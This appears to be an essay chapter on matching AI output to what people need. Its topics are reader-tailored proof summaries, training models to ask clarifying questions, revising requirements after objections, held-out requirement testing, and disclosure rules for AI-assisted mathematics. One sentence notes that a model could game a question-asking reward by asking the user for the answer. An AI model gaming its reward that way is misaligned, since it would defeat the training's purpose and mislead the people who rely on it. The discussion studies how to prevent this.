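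Yu and Jia (2025), in *Truth Without Comprehension*, propose that every proof should have a version that fits a given reader's limits. Each reader $a$ has a budget $\beta(a)$, which might be an afternoon's reading, and a tolerance $\delta(a)$ for how far the version may depart from the full proof. A version with cost $c$ and departure $d$ is suitable if

$$c\le\beta(a),\qquad d\le\delta(a),$$

and the reader accepts it. An expert might get the central argument with the routine calculations removed, while a proof assistant checks everything.

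$d$ is hard to measure. Yu and Jia admit that there is no standard measure of how much meaning a summary loses, and that people will disagree about how much loss is acceptable. If enough loss is allowed, "the theorem is true" would count as a version of any proof. They suggest replacing deep branches of a proof with cryptographic hashes. These short codes would reveal any later change to the omitted part, but they wouldn't help a reader understand it.

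Yu and Jia also conceded that some proofs may have no version that is both short enough for a person to read and faithful enough to be worth reading. They thought AI-written proofs might be especially hard to compress. The Riemann proof is one encouraging exception, since it lost more than 99% of its lines within days, but a shorter proof isn't necessarily easier to follow.

### Asking what the request left out

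All of these remedies assume that people have said what they want, but often they haven't. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026) used a language model to look for underspecified questions in popular benchmarks, and found that they made up about 16% to more than half of the questions, depending on the benchmark. The question in its title doesn't specify which championship, which year or how to measure wealth. When the researchers rewrote such questions to remove the ambiguity but kept the expected answers the same, models answered more of them correctly.

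In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues at Berkeley proposed cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a way to build this uncertainty into a machine's objective. A person and a robot work towards the same reward, but only the person knows what it is. The robot starts with a range of possible rewards and revises their probabilities as it observes what the person says and does, so it treats a request as evidence about the goal rather than as the goal itself.

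Take Tegmark's passenger, who asks to reach the airport as fast as possible. Suppose 5% of passengers care only about speed, and all of them use these words. The other 95% also care about comfort, but a fifth of them use the same words when they are late. Among passengers who make the request, the share who also care about comfort is

$$\frac{0.95\times0.2}{0.95\times0.2+0.05}\approx 79\%.$$

A car that reasoned in this way would hurry without making its passenger sick.

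The same reasoning applies to deciding whether to ask the user a question. Suppose 60% of people who request a proof need only the result, and the others want to understand it. A bare certificate is worth 10 to the first group and 2 to the second. A readable account is worth 10 to the second group but only 7 to the first, because it takes longer to produce. If the system doesn't ask, it should write the readable account, which is worth 8.2 on average. If it asks and then delivers the right thing, the user gets 10 minus the nuisance of the question, so it should ask if the nuisance is less than 1.8. If 95% of people needed only the certificate, delivering it without asking would be worth 9.6 on average, and the limit would fall to 0.4.

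Language models don't strike this balance well by default. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) finds that they recognise ambiguity but rarely ask about it. Li, Wu and Meng (2026) write in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* that instructing models to ask doesn't solve the problem, because they then ask about every query or ask questions too vague to help.

Li and colleagues instead reward a question according to how much the simulated user's reply raises the probability a fixed model assigns to the correct answer. If a reply raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.6, the reward is $\ln(0.6/0.1)\approx1.8$. If a vague question leaves it at 0.1, the reward is zero. A separate reward trains the model to ask only when the query is ambiguous. A model could exploit the first reward by asking the user for the answer, so the simulated user has to refuse such questions.

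*Asking What Matters* (2026) trained a model to ask questions about programming tasks before another system attempted them. That system succeeded about 37% of the time, matching its success rate with GPT-5's questions, but the trained model asked an average of 3.0 questions, compared with 5.1 for GPT-5. Extra questions often didn't help and sometimes worsened the results by adding irrelevant information. *When and What to Ask* (2026) also reports better answers after training on conversations in which gaps in the user's request were marked.

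The tests are all limited because somebody wrote down the missing information in advance. A simulated user can supply it on demand, but a real user may not know the answer yet. The 2016 framework similarly assumes that the person knows the reward and that the robot's list of possibilities includes it. A system that never considers that a mathematician might want to reuse a method won't discover that need by asking about deadlines or file formats.

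### When the requirement changes after the answer

People often discover a requirement by seeing an answer that violates it. In an example from *Why Correct Answers Are Not Enough* (Yang, 2026), an AI system plans public services for several districts, and software verifies a proof that no permitted plan costs less. Residents of some districts then object that they would have to wait far too long.

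The proof is correct, but the residents want a different requirement. Yang suggests that experts use AI to turn the residents' complaint into a limit on waiting times and then look for a plan that meets it.

Suppose the original plan costs $10 million a year and leaves one district with a 12-week wait, while the cheapest plan with a four-week limit costs $13 million. The original proof still shows that no plan that satisfies the residents can cost less than $10 million, because adding a requirement can only rule plans out. Officials can now decide whether shorter waits are worth the extra $3 million. If no plan had met the limit, they could have added resources or relaxed another requirement.

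This works only if residents have a way to object and someone with authority has to respond, as Yang emphasises. The new limit is also a proxy. A clinic could meet it by delaying when patients officially join the waiting list, and residents would have to object again.

AI systems can help draft the revised rules. In *Towards Neuro-symbolic Causal Rule Synthesis, Verification, and Evaluation*, Rehan, Ghahremani and Adriano (2026) used language models to break goals, such as responding correctly to a sudden obstacle, into conditions and translate those into logic. In their design, a program checks the resulting rules for contradictions and safety violations before they are adopted. They tried a prototype on two driving scenarios. The residents are still needed, because the program can't detect a rule that everyone forgot.

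### Training across many requirements

In *Alignment via Generalization*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose that developers write many separate requirements instead of trying to put everything into one objective. Each requirement would have its own measure, test situations and threshold for acceptable performance. Developers would train the system on some requirements and test it on others it had never seen.

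Setting a separate threshold for each kind of situation prevents a system from making up for a serious failure with many trivial successes. Suppose one driving situation in 10,000 is a hazard. Car A has an average error of 0.100 in routine driving and 0.9 in hazards, while car B has 0.101 in routine driving and 0.1 in hazards. Averaged over all driving, A's error is about 0.1001 and B's is about 0.1010, so A looks better. If each car must keep its error below 0.2 in both routine driving and hazards, only B passes.

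Developers can hold some requirements out of training to test whether the system has learned more than how to pass the ones it trained on. For example, the developer of a theorem prover might reward valid proofs, accurate citations and defined notation, then test whether readers can find the hardest step. Good results on many such unseen requirements would be better evidence that the prover meets readers' needs than another high score on validity.

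Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua calculate how much testing this would take. They score each requirement by the square of the amount by which the system exceeds the threshold, with all errors between 0 and 1. The misalignment gap is the average score over the whole population of requirements minus the average over the training ones. Their simplest method estimates it to within $\epsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, using

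$$N=\left\lceil\frac{8\ln(4/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}\right\rceil$$

fresh requirements. For $\epsilon=0.1$ and 95% confidence, that is 3,506.

Even this test is coarse. A system that met every training requirement but exceeded every new threshold by 0.3 would have a gap of only 0.09, which the test might not distinguish from zero. Reducing $\epsilon$ to 0.01 would take about 350,000 fresh requirements. The paper also gives a method that needs fewer test examples in total, but somebody still has to supply the requirements.

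The guarantee covers only the kinds of requirement that developers thought to include. If none of them concerns readability, a system can pass every test and still be unreadable. The guarantee also holds only if developers finish training before they draw the test requirements. A team that repeatedly adjusts its system after seeing the test results is training on the test requirements. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua say that choosing faithful requirements, and knowing when success will carry over to new ones, are open problems.

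### Disclosure and Tao's rule

Institutions can also change what authors have to provide. The Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics, published in June 2026 after a workshop the previous year, makes 23 recommendations to mathematicians, organisations, funders and policymakers. The International Mathematical Union endorsed it. Tao calls it an excellent starting point and quotes its recommendations that authors disclose the tools they used, give precise references, and supply formal proofs where feasible. He also quotes its recommendations that authors make an active effort to credit earlier work, since AI tools often fail to, and that credit and responsibility stay with people.

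An author can comply with a disclosure rule and reveal little, for example by writing that "AI tools assisted with this work". *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* recommends disclosing more specific information, including how many problems the developers attempted and abandoned, who reviewed the statements, and which definitions are new. OpenAI's August release gave a cost per problem but not the number of attempts. Ten solutions from 12 attempts would be a very different achievement from ten out of 10,000, and would require a different amount of checking by others.

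Under Tao's own, stricter rule, authors shouldn't publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it that also credits the right people. This makes the people who want credit for the theorem responsible for understanding it. They could still memorise a talk that an AI system wrote, so a useful version of the rule would need unscripted questions, such as what goes wrong if one assumption is dropped.

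The main objection is that this would withhold true and useful results. When Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, he had not yet mastered large parts of it. A strict version of the rule would have made him wait, perhaps for years. In the meantime, mathematicians could not have relied on the theorem, and some might have tried to prove it themselves. Outside readers could not have begun to explain the argument either, so fewer people would have been working to understand it.

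Yu and Jia describe a more general case for letting machines lead. Its supporters point out that people used calculus for over a century before anyone made it rigorous. This history is weak evidence that understanding will follow, because early users of calculus already had methods they could apply and teach, while the Riemann proof was rigorous but gave people no such methods.

If "published" in the rule means any public release, the objection seems decisive for important theorems. If it means only journal publication, authors could still post a proof and register its statement. Tao's support for Palomar suggests he would accept this, since the registry takes AI-generated proofs and is explicitly not a peer-reviewed journal.

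*Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* suggests labelling results by how much scrutiny they have had. At the lowest level, only a proof assistant has checked the proof. At the second, the statements are in separate files for auditing. At the third, a named expert has audited them, and at the highest, someone has also published a defence of the match between the formal and informal claims. These labels would help an engineer or a number theorist decide whether to rely on a theorem. They don't record whether anyone can explain the proof, so Tao's condition would need a separate label.

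A registry could then list a theorem on the day Lean accepts it, and a journal could publish it after the talk. Users who need only the result would not have to wait. Mathematicians would still have to decide who gets the journal article if the first person able to give the talk is not the one who prompted the AI.
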